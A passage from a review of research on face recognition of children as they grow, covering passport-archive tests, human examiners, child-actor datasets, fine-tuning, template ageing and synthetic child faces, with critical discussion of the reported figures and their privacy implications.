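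| Age in the earlier picture | FAR at the adult threshold | TAR at the adult threshold | TAR when the FAR is 0.1% for that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3% | 91.8% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 1% | 93.1% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 95.2% | 88.2% |

For four-year-olds, the adult threshold adds about 14 points to the TAR by letting through thirteen times as many strangers.

False matches were most common among babies. At the adult threshold, Algorithm E wrongly matched 11.64% of pairs of different babies, and Algorithm B 21.8%. When the stranger in the second picture was ten years older than the baby, Algorithm E's false matches fell to 0.01%, because babies look more like each other than like older children.

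The same thing happens, less sharply, at later ages, and it affects searches for an adult's childhood pictures. For pairs of photographs taken at six and sixteen, Algorithm A at its adult threshold wrongly matched only 0.01% of strangers but missed 80.9% of true pairs. A threshold chosen for that age and gap raised false matches to the usual 0.1% and cut misses to 67.5%. A searcher who knows that the gallery holds childhood pictures can therefore lower the threshold and find some of the missed pairs, with a false match rate no higher than in a search among adults. If the pictures are undated, software that estimates age from a face could show which ones are from childhood.

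The Australian results agree with NIST's 2019 finding that false positives are more common among children. NIST's current figures are less informative about children. Its page on demographic effects, with tables last updated in March 2025, reports false matches between good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each program's threshold so that about one pair in 33,000 matches overall, which is thirty times stricter than Michalski's setting. The only age comparison is between people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35, so a buyer of face recognition software in 2026 cannot look up how a program performs on children.

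NIST notes on that page that a group may get extra false matches because it appeared too rarely in the training data, which is plausible for children. It also notes that when a program compares the probe with each stored picture in turn, the effect grows if both the collection and the searches include many people from the affected group. A child's picture is therefore more likely to falsely match a stranger in a collection of school photographs than in a collection of employee photographs.

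### Searching visa photographs

All of Michalski's results come from one-to-one comparisons. The search that NIST ran on visa photographs for its 2014 evaluation shows what happens to children when a program has to find them in a collection. Ngan and Grother describe a gallery of 19,972 people of all ages. The testers searched it once for each of those people, using another photograph, and 203,082 times for people who were not in it. Michalski reports the miss rates of the most accurate program when the threshold allowed a false positive in 0.5% of the searches for absent people:

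| Age | Mean gap between pictures | Searches that missed the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.6 years | 70% |
| 4–8 | 3.0 years | 40% |
| 9–13 | 3.9 years | 29% |
| 14–19 | 2.7 years | 5.7% |

The time between photographs cannot explain why the youngest group did worst, because its gap was the shortest. That group had only 57 people, so its true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 82%, but even 58% is high.

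These rates are much worse than Algorithm E's, which missed 6.4% of ten-year-olds after three years. The software was older and visa photographs vary more in quality, but the stricter threshold matters at least as much. To keep false positives to one search in 200 with a gallery of about 20,000, a program that compares the probe with each picture separately can make only about one false match in four million comparisons. Michalski's threshold allowed one in a thousand. The stricter threshold rejects more true pairs among children, whose scores are already lower.

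Ngan and Grother report that people become easier to recognize throughout their lives, and that this affects accuracy more than any other factor. They split the trend into two parts: older people's pictures match each other better, and older people are easier to tell from strangers. The 2019 findings agree with this for childhood, but they also show more false positives among the elderly, which is hard to reconcile with the second part. The two tests used different photographs and programs from different years, so the trend may not hold for old age in newer software.

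### Trained examiners

A person often makes the final decision, for example when a passport officer checks a pair that the software has flagged. Michalski first showed 35 examiners from a government agency 100 pairs of pictures of children and 100 pairs of adults. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person. The examiners judged 92% of the adult pairs correctly and 74% of the child pairs. They also took longer on the child pairs, about 17 seconds each compared with 14 for the adult pairs.

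*The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* (Michalski, Heyer and Semmler, 2019) reports a later and larger test, in which 120 examiners from the same agency judged 23,760 pairs in total. Their experience ranged from one month to 36 years, and nearly all had some training. Each examiner saw one pair from every combination of age and gap, 198 in all, half showing the same child and half showing different children. Selecting the pairs took four months. To find different children who looked alike, the team had Cognitec's software search the archive for each child and chose from the thirty most similar faces of the right age and sex. Two other people then checked every pair for differences in lighting, pose and picture quality.

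The examiners were right 81.8% of the time. They did worst with babies, at 59% to 71% depending on the gap between photographs; guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher for older children and shorter gaps, and peaked at 95% for sixteen-year-olds photographed two years apart. Each of those figures is based on 120 judgements, so small differences between neighbouring ages mean little.

The examiners recognized 87.0% of the pairs that showed the same child and rejected 76.7% of the pairs that did not. A longer gap between the pictures had no clear effect on accuracy for same-child pairs. However, the examiners wrongly accepted noticeably more pairs of different children once the pictures were more than seven years apart, while their confidence hardly changed.

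Michalski and colleagues think that examiners make allowances for growth. If nobody knows how much a nose can change between five and fifteen, almost any difference looks possible. They also suggest that "same" becomes the default answer out of habit, because nearly every pair that passport staff see at work shows one person. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, but if habit alone were responsible, examiners should have wrongly accepted strangers about equally often at every age gap, and they did not.

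The examiners all worked for one agency, but they gave very different accounts of how they decided. Just over half mentioned the ears, about a third the nose, about a third the eyes, and one in six gut feeling. Some said they started with the whole face, while others said they never looked at it as a whole. The nose is a poor guide in small children because it grows quickly between the ages of one and six and doesn't take on a recognizable adult form until around eight. Agencies train their staff mainly with pictures of adults. Michalski and colleagues suggest training them instead on the features that stay most stable during childhood, though nobody has established which those are.

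The examiners' 87% and Algorithm E's 84% for ten-year-olds photographed again at twenty are not directly comparable, and Michalski warns against such comparisons between people and programs. The examiners wrongly accepted 23% of the strangers, while the program accepted 0.1%. But the examiners' strangers were lookalikes that software had picked out, and the program's were random children of the same age and sex. A fair test would have run Algorithm E on the examiners' pairs, but nobody did this.

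It is safer to compare the patterns in human and software results than the totals. Both people and software match babies poorly and do better with older children, but they respond differently to a long gap between photos. When the threshold is set to hold false matches steady, software misses more true pairs as the gap grows. People keep accepting pairs as matches, and so accept more pairs that show different people. A human check may therefore not correct the results of a search that starts from an old childhood photo, because the software returns the faces most like the one in the photo, and examiners are worst at rejecting these when the gap is eight or ten years.

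A 2015 experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues, which Michalski describes, came closer to that situation. Software searched 20,000 people from the Australian passport database and returned the eight best candidates for each probe, and students had to pick the right person or say that none of them was. They were right in 39% of the trials with children aged six to thirteen, whose pictures were 6.2 years apart on average, and in 45% of the trials with adults, whose pictures were 9.7 years apart. The students had no training and did 306 trials in an hour, or about twelve seconds each, so trained staff would probably do better, but the figures give a rough idea of what a casual searcher could do with only a list of candidates.

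### Adults over the same stretch of time

Measuring how much of the loss comes from childhood rather than time requires pictures of adults taken over similar gaps, such as police mugshots. In *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain used 147,784 pictures of 18,007 repeat offenders from a sheriff's office in Florida and 82,450 pictures of 9,572 offenders from the Michigan State Police. Everyone was at least eighteen in their first picture and had several more taken over at least five years. The Florida pictures spanned 8.5 years on average, and the longest series spanned 16.

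The team fitted the same kind of straight-line model that Deb and Jain used for the Indian children. The best-known estimate is that 99% of the people in the Florida set would stay above the threshold for a FAR of 0.01% for up to 10.5 years. The study's other estimate was 8.5 years. For the Indian children, the estimate was that 80% would stay above the threshold for two to two and a half years, at a looser FAR of 0.1%.

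For the same program, adults' scores fell by one standard deviation in 7.0 years in Florida and 9.3 years in Michigan. Children's scores in the Indian set fell by that much in 4.1 to 4.6 years. The comparison is rough because each standard deviation comes from its own collection, but it agrees in direction with the Clarkson finding that children's scores drop about three times as fast as adults'.

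The 99% figure describes people's trend lines, and a single picture can score well below its owner's line if the light is poor or the person has a black eye. The paper includes two photographs of one person, at 19 and 25, that scored 0.41 when compared, just under the 0.42 needed even at a FAR of 0.1%. The scores also did not fit the bell-shaped distribution that the model assumes, so the team used bootstrapping, resampling people rather than individual scores. This makes the trend estimates more trustworthy, but it does not show that 99% of searches would succeed.

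The mugshot study also shows the effect of updating the software. With an earlier version of the same commercial program, the 99% mark lasted 6.5 years on the same Florida pictures. With the newer version it lasted 10.5 years, although scores fell slightly faster with time, by 0.143 standard deviations a year compared with 0.136. The gain came from better separation between true pairs and strangers, which allowed the threshold to drop from 0.53 to 0.49.

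Accuracy on children's photographs has probably improved in a similar way since 2017. Nobody outside the agency can measure the improvement by running a 2026 program on Michalski's archive, so the 84.3% for people photographed at ten and twenty is best treated as a low estimate of what the best current software would achieve on the same portraits.

For still longer periods, the only evidence is from examples. Ngan and Grother tested three leading commercial programs on published portraits of the four Brown sisters, photographed together every year from 1975 to 2014. One program matched each sister's first picture with her later ones at about 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, at a FAR of 0.1%. Its scores tended to fall with time, and the lowest, after forty years, was 0.576 against a threshold of 0.565. The other two programs missed some of the pairs. Ngan and Grother called this an existence proof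 that one-to-one matching can work over thirty years, but noted that searching a large collection requires stronger scores. The test covered only four women in carefully made portraits, so it can't show how often such matching would work.

They also pointed out that ageing matters less than it seems for some uses, because software improves and governments reissue documents faster than faces age. This is reassuring for passports, because a new picture replaces a ten-year-old's portrait at fifteen, but a school portrait that a parent put online when the child was ten is not replaced.

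## Tests that match childhood photographs with adult ones

The pictures that parents post online don't follow the strict rules set for passport portraits. To test whether software can link an ordinary childhood photograph with the adult, researchers need ordinary pictures of the same person at both ages, with a reliable name and date for each. They have found them in family albums and in published photographs of child actors taken as they grew up. These collections are more relevant to privacy than any passport archive, but they are small, and few of the pairs in them show the same person as a child and as an adult.

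### Family albums and child actors

The oldest collection, FG-NET, dates from 2002 and contains snapshots of 82 people at different ages. Most are scans of printed photographs, and Bhardwaj (2016) warns in *Child Face Recognition Establishing Baseline Performance Metrics* that scanning loses some of the face's measurements and adds flaws. Only about 400 of the 1,002 images show anyone under 15, according to *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*.

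Bhardwaj worked at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where Karl Ricanek's group built the main collection of child actors' photographs, In the Wild Child Celebrity (ITWCC). Under the original rules, given in Sodomsky's *An Evaluation of Longitudinal Face Recognition Performance* (2014), each person needed at least three dated photographs, two of them from before the age of sixteen, and each picture had to show a single face from the front. The average age in a person's last picture was 16.3, so many of the children never appear as adults. Bhardwaj enlarged the set with pictures from film databases and fan sites, and the group later enlarged it again.

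| Collection | People | Photographs | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 82 | 1,002 | 0–69 |
| ITWCC, 2014 | 304 | 1,718 | 0–32 |
| ITWCC-2, 2016 | 501 | 32,511 | 0–32 |
| ITWCC, 2019 selection | 745 | 7,990 | 0–32 |
| AgeDB | 568 | 16,488 | 1–101 |
| Large Age-Gap (LAG) | 1,010 | 3,828 | No exact ages |

AgeDB spans whole lifetimes, and its makers gathered the photographs by hand, but only 183 of them, about 1%, show someone under sixteen. LAG has at least one photograph of each person marked "child/young" and several marked adult, so every person in it can supply a childhood photograph and an adult one to match.

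### Results on child actors, 2014 to 2019

*A review of face recognition against longitudinal child faces* (Ricanek, Bhardwaj and Sodomsky, 2015) reports Sodomsky's tests of FaceVACS, a commercial program from Cognitec, and five academic methods whose designers had chosen by hand which patterns in a face to measure. When the programs compared every picture with every other, FaceVACS had a true accept rate of 37% at a false accept rate of 1%, while the academic methods reached between 12% and 25%. In searches among 301 people, the best method ranked the right person first 25% of the time.

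The Wilmington group then ran the same kind of test on each larger collection, comparing a person's youngest pictures with the later ones. In the latest round, *Face Recognition Algorithm Bias* (Srinivas, Ricanek and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial programs, two government ones and one free one, all of which used neural networks trained on adult faces. The table shows the best single program on each measure.

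| Year | People | TAR at FAR 1% | TAR at FAR 0.1% | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 301 | 30.3% | 19.1% | 25% |
| 2016 | 501 | 37.1% | 18.3% | 34.6% |
| 2019 | 745 | 87.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The collections differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a change this large in three years must come mostly from better software. The eight programs tested in 2019 still varied widely, matching from 43.4% to 75.9% at a FAR of 0.1%. Rescaling and averaging the scores from all eight raised the best result to 78.2%. Bahmani and Schuckers later quoted the 78.2% at a FAR of 0.01%, but the table in the 2019 study gives 0.1%, which allows ten times as many false accepts.

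None of these figures measures how often a program matches a childhood photograph with an adult one. The 2019 test compared each person's youngest picture with all the others, including any others from the same age, and the average age in the collection was 12.75. If the ages spread evenly around that average, with the reported standard deviation of four years, only about one picture in ten shows an adult. The pooled figure does not show which pairs failed, so the best program could have reached 75.9% whether it missed every adult picture or matched most of them. The 2016 test has the same weakness, because the younger pictures were taken at about nine and a half on average and the later ones at about twelve.

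Bhardwaj also ran the comparison the other way, storing each person's oldest pictures and searching with younger ones. The best program ranked the right person first in 37.7% of those searches, against 34.6% in the original direction. When the gallery held all the other pictures of the same person, the figure was 92.9%. ITWCC-2 has about 65 pictures per person, so a search usually finds one taken at a similar age, and some are probably stills from the same video. This supports the point that an album spanning several years makes its owner easier to identify than a single old picture does.

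### A child in one picture and an adult in the other

Sodomsky's thesis contains one of the few tests that keep child-to-adult pairs separate. It sorted the 2014 pictures into three-year age bands and compared one band with another, and FaceVACS again did best. These are its results for the bands compared with pictures taken at eighteen or over:

| Age in the earlier picture | Same-person pairs | TAR at FAR 1% |
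|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 84 | 19.1% |
| 12–14 | 247 | 29.6% |
| 15–17 | 418 | 45.6% |

The 19.1% rate comes from 16 matches among 84 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 29%, and they weren't, because several came from the same person. There were only 44 pairs for children under nine, and Sodomsky dropped them. The other age bands also look noisy. Pictures taken at ages three to five matched those taken at twelve to fourteen in 27.8% of cases, but matched those taken at nine to eleven in only 13.7%, even though the age gap was smaller.

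Small collections also limit how strict a test can be. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, notes that a benchmark with 3,000 pairs of strangers cannot reliably measure a FAR of 0.01%, because fewer than one of those pairs would be expected to match. Sodomsky's comparison of nine-to-eleven-year-olds with adults had 2,604 pairs of strangers, so two or three of them would determine the threshold at a FAR of 0.1%.

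On the 2014 pictures, FaceVACS matched 19.1% of child-to-adult pairs, about 63% of the 30.3% it matched with all ages pooled. If the best program of 2019 had kept the same proportion, it would have matched about 55% of child-to-adult pairs at a FAR of 1%. The true rate was probably higher, since better software tends to lose less accuracy on difficult pairs, as MagFace did compared with FaceNet on the Clarkson schoolchildren. The estimate is only a rough guess because it rests on sixteen matches by an obsolete program.

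Bahmani and Schuckers tested networks on child-to-adult pairs from LAG. At a FAR of 0.01%, their best network matched 29.7% of the pairs, while FaceNet matched only 10.5%. The test included many more people than Sodomsky's and used a threshold a hundred times stricter. However, the "child/young" photographs may include teenagers, who are easier to match with their adult faces than small children are.

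Bahmani and Schuckers also used AgeDB to measure how quickly scores fall. They compared pictures of people under fifteen with later pictures of the same people, taken at age twenty or younger. MagFace's average score dropped by 0.022 a year, compared with 0.004 for pairs of adult pictures in the same collection. Like the results from the school cohorts, this shows that growth lowers scores much faster than adult ageing does.

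With no time between the pictures, the fitted average similarity score for the young AgeDB pairs was about 0.44, against 0.745 for the posed school portraits. At the school cohort's rate of decline, a posed pair would take about nine years to fall to 0.44. Adults in AgeDB started even lower, at 0.37, so the low starting score has more to do with the photography than with childhood. Uncontrolled photography removes most of the margin before growth begins to matter. The figures for the young pairs are rough because they rest on at most 109 people.

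Newer results specifically for pairs with one photograph taken before age thirteen and the other after eighteen are hard to find, though some may exist. Much recent work uses a standard AgeDB test with pairs taken thirty years apart. *Position* uses it, and so does *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025), which tested whether chatbots that accept images can tell if two pictures show the same person. AgeDB has so few children that nearly all of those pairs must show the same person at two adult ages. A high score is therefore no evidence that a network can recognize a grown child, even though a thirty-year gap sounds harder than the one between ages ten and twenty.

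Papers also often report accuracy, the share of all pairs judged correctly. Like the equal error rate, it is usually measured at a threshold that would produce far too many false matches in a search of a large collection.

### Toddlers and their adult faces

Another Wilmington project, *Face Recognition: How Easy Is It to Match Newborns or Toddlers to Their Adultselves* (Goli, 2024), tested the hardest version of the problem. It used people with one picture from before the age of about four and another from eighteen or later, with 74 people from FG-NET, 140 from LAG and 42 from a version of ITWCC. Goli compared every early picture with every adult one using two freely available networks, ArcFace and the older VGG-Face.

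Goli wanted to show that software could not match newborns and toddlers with their adult faces. The project was a collaboration with a medical school in Virginia, and funding for paediatric teaching tools depended on that result. The researchers therefore had little reason to look for the strongest program, and they used off-the-shelf networks that nobody had adapted to children.

The project's main results are precisions of 47.5% to 74.1%, meaning the share of reported matches that were correct. They are hard to interpret because precision depends on how many strangers are in the test, and Goli does not give a FAR. The raw counts are more useful. On FG-NET, ArcFace compared 73 pairs of photographs of the same person and 5,256 pairs of strangers, and no threshold in Goli's table gives it a precision above about 12%. The published precision of 60.2% probably comes from rescaling the two groups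 to the same size.

Goli's counts also show how many true pairs each network would match at a FAR close to 1%. The scores come in steps of 0.1, so the FAR cannot be exactly the same in each row.

| Network and photographs | True pairs matched | Strangers matched |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, FG-NET | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| VGG-Face, FG-NET | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| ArcFace, celebrities | About 20% | 1.1% |
| VGG-Face, celebrities | 11.0% | 1.1% |

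The networks did roughly ten to twenty times better than chance, so something in a toddler's face persists into adulthood. But even at a permissive threshold, they missed at least four in five true pairs. The ArcFace row for celebrities is approximate because the counts add up to 192 true pairs, although there were only 182 people.

In ArcFace's FG-NET test, at least 28 pairs of strangers scored as more alike than any true pair. A toddler and an unrelated adult should not look that similar, so these are probably cropping errors or wrong labels. If so, ArcFace did somewhat better than the table suggests. In a collection this small, a few bad images can decide the result. A threshold that accepted only five pairs of strangers, or 0.1%, would have matched none of the true pairs.

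### What experts expected in 2014

Ten years earlier, a journalist had asked researchers whether childhood pictures posted online would identify people as adults. Quartz's *Posting your kids' pictures online*, which first appeared in *The Atlantic*, gave a rough lower limit of age seven, below which a child's photograph would be very difficult to match with one of the same person as an adult. Stuart Gibson, a forensic researcher at the University of Kent who builds models that artificially age children's faces, regarded seven as the earliest age from which how a face will age can be estimated reliably.

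Later results for babies and toddlers support that judgement. Goli's networks missed most pairs, and Hossain and colleagues found that babies are hard to match even with pictures of themselves taken less than two years later. *Image conditions for machine based face recognition of juvenile faces* (2019) describes an earlier study by Ling and colleagues, which also found it extremely difficult to verify children up to the age of eight.

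The judgement looks too pessimistic for children of five or six in good photographs. In Michalski's passport archive, the best program matched 68.3% of pairs taken at six and sixteen, at a FAR of 0.1%. Sixteen-year-olds are not quite adults, but most of their growth is over. Match rates in that archive fall gradually as the children get younger, with no abrupt change at seven.

Anil Jain of Michigan State University expected the best systems to stay highly accurate for portraits taken less than ten years apart, though less so for children. His prediction has held up well. Systems scored 93.1% on passport archive pictures taken at fourteen and twenty-four, and a mugshot study that Jain co-wrote found a similar limit for adults. Jain also warned that snapshots and surveillance video would be harder, and the results on LAG and AgeDB confirm this.

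Stefano Soatto of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that a model could learn to ignore the effects of age if it had enough pictures. These were hard to collect because a long study would need people's consent. Yana Welinder, a legal scholar at Stanford, expected progress once social networks had built up pictures of the same people at different ages. Soatto also doubted that machines would ever surpass people at recognizing faces. There is still no good test of this for child-to-adult pairs, because nobody seems to have given the same pairs to both trained examiners and a current program.

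### How the choice of people and pictures affects the results

Child actors are unusual subjects because photographers and publicists select their pictures. Sodomsky marked 516 of the 1,718 images in the first ITWCC set as showing make-up. Make-up, costumes and posed expressions may make a face harder to match across the years, while good lighting makes it easier. The results could therefore be better or worse for a child whose parents post holiday snapshots.

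The way researchers selected pictures mostly made the tests easier. The 2014 rules excluded faces turned away from the camera, and for the 2019 test Srinivas and colleagues kept only the best-quality pictures of each person at each age, up to three. Bhardwaj's programs left out the 9% to 34% of ITWCC-2 pictures in which they found no usable face. In real use, a face that the software cannot detect is a miss, so a search through somebody's snapshots would do worse than the published rates suggest.

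The age of the photographs, by contrast, probably lowers the match rates in these tests. The adults in these sets were photographed as children years ago, often on film or with early digital cameras. Children today have many more pictures taken of them, and most are sharper. A collection built from their photographs in the 2030s would probably give higher match rates with the same software.

Errors in the labels add noise to the results. When Bhardwaj's team knew the year of a picture but not the day, they entered 15 June, which could make a child's age wrong by up to about half a year. That hardly matters over a ten-year gap, but a wrong year on a fan site could put a picture in the wrong age band. A wrong name is worse because it labels pictures of two different people as the same person. Good software will reject the match, and the test will count that correct rejection as a miss.

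The most serious problem may be overlap with the training data. ITWCC and LAG consist of celebrities, as do the training sets of most academic networks. If a network has already learned to give similar templates to an actor's photographs at twelve and at thirty, testing it on that actor is little help in predicting how well it would recognize someone outside its training data. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge the problem only for the adult photographs they used for comparison, which come from a well-known public collection. Overlap there would inflate the adult results and make the gap between children and adults look larger than it is.

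Goli's results give a weak hint about the size of the effect. FG-NET consists mostly of family photographs, so its people are much less likely to be in a celebrity training set. ArcFace matched about twice as many true pairs among the celebrities as in FG-NET, which is what overlap would produce. But VGG-Face, which also learned from celebrities, did no better on the celebrities than on FG-NET. Image quality could explain ArcFace's difference just as well, because the FG-NET pictures are mostly old scans.

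## Training systems on children's faces

Most of the networks in these tests learned from photographs of adult celebrities, so their errors on children have two possible causes. The training may have included too few children, in which case more photographs of children would help. Or growth may change a face so much that an early photograph contains too little information about the later face for extra training to help much. Training a network on children's faces and measuring how much the error falls gives a rough estimate of each cause's share. The distinction matters for privacy because a developer who obtains enough photographs of children can remove the first kind of error.

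### Fine-tuning

Training a face recognition network from scratch takes millions of photographs, and collections of children's photographs are far smaller. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune a network that already works on adults, which means they briefly continue its training on a small set of children's photographs. Photographs of the same child share a number, called an identity label. The researchers then test the network on other children, because it could score well on the training children by memorising them.

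In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, fine-tuning FaceNet on photographs of 1,119 children outside the CLF set raised its true accept rate on that set from 43.87% to 57.74%, at a false accept rate of 0.01%. The fine-tuned network matched 67.94% of true pairs taken one year apart but only 34.75% of those taken three years apart. The paper does not break down the original network's results by time gap, so fine-tuning may have slowed this decline or only raised accuracy slightly at every gap. The training set also had only about three photographs per child, so it held few examples of the same face growing.

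Better photographs seem to have helped at least as much as training on children's faces. Bahmani and Schuckers tested FaceNet, with no training on children, on the carefully posed Clarkson photographs. At the same false accept rate, it matched 80.1% of true pairs taken one year apart and 43.4% of those taken three years apart. Both figures are higher than the fine-tuned version's results on the rougher Indian photographs.

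### Two thousand children from the web

Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves (2024), in *Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)*, built a much larger training set. They searched the web for keywords describing age and race, instead of celebrities' names as other developers usually do, and used the search engine's own anonymous groupings to decide which pictures showed the same child. A clustering program removed stray faces, and people checked that the rest were young. The training part has about 76,000 pictures of 2,000 children, 500 from each of four racial groups, and toddlers are the largest age group.

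The team trained a network on a large collection of celebrity faces, then trained it again from the start with children's faces added. It tested both versions on 1,016 other children, using 600 pairs of images of the same child and 600 pairs of different children. At a FAR of 1%, the TAR rose from 74.7% to 94.7%, and the equal error rate (EER) fell from 6.99% to 3.00%.

That looks like strong evidence that missing data causes most of the trouble, but the starting point was unusually weak. The team also tested published networks that had learned from the same celebrity collection and no added children:

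| Network | Added children in training | TAR at FAR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, the team's own version | None | 74.7% |
| ArcFace, the team's own version | 2,000 | 94.7% |
| ArcFace, published version | None | 92.7% |
| MagFace, published version | None | 95.8% |
| AdaFace, published version | None | 96.7% |

Adding 2,000 children to the training data brought a poorly trained network up to about the level that well-trained networks reach without them. Medvedev and colleagues did not test this on a well-trained network, where the gain would probably be much smaller. At this FAR the threshold depends on only six pairs of strangers, so differences of a point or two between rows are not meaningful.

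The team also did not control the time between pictures, so its test measures how well a network tells children apart but shows little about how well it recognizes them as they grow. On AgeDB-30, which tests mostly adult faces across thirty-year gaps, adding children's faces to the training data raised the TAR only from 82.9% to 83.2%.

### Real and generated faces at Clarkson

The January 2026 experiment by Hossain and Schuckers tests the effect of growth most directly. They trained on four-fifths of the Clarkson schoolchildren and kept the rest for testing. They tested MagFace as published, after fine-tuning on real photographs of the training group, and after fine-tuning on those photographs plus 3,500 artificial ones.

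Hossain and Schuckers made the artificial faces with StyleGAN2-ADA, a program that learns from a set of pictures to produce similar new ones. They trained it only on the training group and generated far more faces than they needed. They then discarded images with visible defects and any that a commercial face matcher scored as too similar to a real training photograph.

| Version of MagFace | EER, 6 months apart | EER, 36 months apart |
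|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Fine-tuned on real children | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Fine-tuned on real and generated faces | 0.07% | 0.98% |

Training on real photographs alone removed about a quarter of the three-year error, a similar share to that in the CLF experiment. Adding the generated faces removed about 60%.

Most of that improvement had appeared by six months, when the children had hardly grown. The best version cut the error by 1.11 points at six months and 1.51 points at three years. The extra error that came with thirty more months of growth fell only from 1.31 points to 0.91. This split is rough because error rates don't divide neatly into parts, but it suggests that training mainly improved the network's ability to tell children apart and did less to help it handle growth.

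The test group was also small, though Hossain and Schuckers do not state how many children it contained. They describe about three years of data, which fits the 2022 version of the collection, but their table of datasets lists the later version, with 330 children over eight years. A fifth of the 231 children in the 2022 version is about 46, of whom perhaps 27 had photographs taken three years apart. With two photographs per session, each of those children would give four true pairs, or about 110 in total. The three error rates at 36 months would then correspond to roughly three, two and one missed pairs. The later version would give several times as many pairs, but from only about 66 children. In either case, an EER of 0.07% is less than one miss in a thousand pairs, which a test of this size can barely measure.

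Hossain and Schuckers give no confidence intervals and report results for only one split of the children into training and test groups. Repeating the experiment with five different test groups would test every child once and show how much the result depends on which children are in the test group. The best version improves on the published network at all six gaps, which is encouraging, but all six results come from the same children.

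The paper's explanation for the gain is also hard to follow. It argues that real photographs catch each child at only a few ages, while generated faces fill in the variation between them without changing who the child is. For that to work, each generated face would need the identity label of a real child, but the paper never explains what labels the generated faces carried. The filter also removed the faces that most resembled real training children, and a face that doesn't look like a particular child is a poor example of that child at another age.

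If each one counted as a new person, the network would have had 3,500 more people to tell apart. That would make it better at distinguishing young faces, which fits the large improvement at six months, but would teach it nothing about how one face grows. The gain might also come simply from more varied pictures. Hossain and Schuckers list a comparison with ordinary methods of varying photographs as future work, along with tests on other networks and children.

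The longest gap was three years, so none of these results apply to matching a child's picture with an adult's. The evidence from fine-tuning on babies is weaker still. Hossain and colleagues adjusted MagFace's templates so that they still distinguished one child from another, but a second program could no longer tell from them at which visit a picture was taken. For children enrolled at two and a half to three, the TAR after 20 to 24 months was 63.6%, compared with 51.1% before the adjustment, at a FAR of 0.1%. They trained on 80% of thirty children, which leaves six for testing, perhaps only one of them in that age group. The 51.1% is also the figure for the whole collection, so the two rates may not describe the same children.

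### Ageing the template or the photograph

Another approach keeps the network unchanged and adjusts the templates instead. If faces tend to change in similar ways between the ages of six and twenty, a program can estimate a six-year-old's template at age twenty and search with that.

The earlier version by Deb and colleagues is the simplest. They averaged the templates of many people at each age and subtracted one average from another to get a direction of ageing. In an invented example with templates of two numbers, the average six-year-old is (0.9, 0.1) and the average twenty-year-old is (0.7, 0.5), so ageing adds (−0.2, +0.4). A child with the template (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.6, 0.6). If the child's real template at twenty is (0.6, 0.5), the similarity rises from 0.90 to almost 1.00. The same shift also moves strangers' templates, so the method helps only if it increases the right child's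 similarity to the adult template more than it increases the others'.

Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2020), in *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging*, replaced the simple shift with a formula whose values a program learns from pairs of photographs of the same child:

aged template = W × (template, age in the old picture, age now) + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts both until the aged template is as close as possible to the template of the real later photograph. Another network can turn the aged template into an aged version of the original photograph.

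The test used pictures of child actors from ITWCC, taken at least ten years apart. The gallery held 2,234 photographs, and the program aged every stored template to the age of the person in the probe.

| Method | Right person ranked first | Ranked first and above the threshold for a FAR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 16.53% | 16.04% |
| FaceNet, templates aged | 21.44% | 19.96% |
| CosFace | 60.72% | 22.91% |
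| CosFace, photographs aged | 64.87% | 23.40% |
| CosFace, templates aged | 66.12% | 25.04% |

Switching from FaceNet to CosFace, a stronger network, improved results far more than ageing the templates did. Ageing gave CosFace about 33 more correct results in 611 searches, but three-quarters of its searches still failed when the score also had to pass the threshold. For children in FG-NET, the collection of family album photos, ageing only raised the share of searches in which CosFace ranked the correct child first from 12.74% to 15.09% when the photos were ten or more years apart.

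Deb and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer of CosFace on the same children. This lowered its accuracy on the standard FG-NET test, which covers all ages, from 94.91% to 93.71%, whereas ageing the templates instead raised it to 95.91%. These differences are only ten or twelve pictures in a set of 1,002, but the drop illustrates a known risk of fine-tuning, that a network can get worse at tasks it already did well.

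Two real kidnappings show how much the method can help a single search. In one, a baby disappeared from a New York hospital at 19 days old, and her family found her when she was 23. The researchers mixed her baby picture with 12,873 other faces and searched for it using her adult one. CosFace ranked the baby picture 3,069th, and ageing the templates moved it up to 268th. In the other case, a boy went missing at five and turned up at 24, and ageing improved his picture's rank from 23rd to first. A person could look through 23 candidates without ageing, and could even look through 268 in a long afternoon. These are only two cases, and police searches use far larger galleries.

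For privacy, the method's speed and convenience matter as much as its accuracy. Ageing the templates raised the time to search 10,000 pictures from 1.56 to 27.45 milliseconds, which is still negligible. The owner of the gallery needs only a known or estimated age for each face. Ageing the photograph works even on a system that the searcher cannot alter. Using pictures aged with the help of CosFace raised the share of searches in which FaceNet ranked the correct person first from 16.53% to 21.11%, although the ageing program had not been trained on FaceNet. The program can also make faces younger, so somebody with an adult's picture could make a younger version and submit it to an ordinary search service. Deb and colleagues did not test this, but going by their results, it would add a few successes per hundred searches.

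The test group contained every ITWCC actor with pictures taken ten or more years apart, so the actors left for training had only shorter gaps between pictures. A company with millions of dated family albums would have far better examples of children growing into adults, and could probably get better results from the method than a university laboratory did.

### Children who never existed

Privacy rules and parents' wishes keep most collections of real children's photos private, so some researchers have turned to artificial faces. In *Child face recognition at scale*, Falkenberg, Ottsen and colleagues generated 1,652 adult faces with StyleGAN3 and made five younger versions of each, the youngest aged one to four. They then made 18 variants of each adult and child image, with a different pose, expression, lighting or image compression. The set, HDA-SynChildFaces, has 188,328 pictures.

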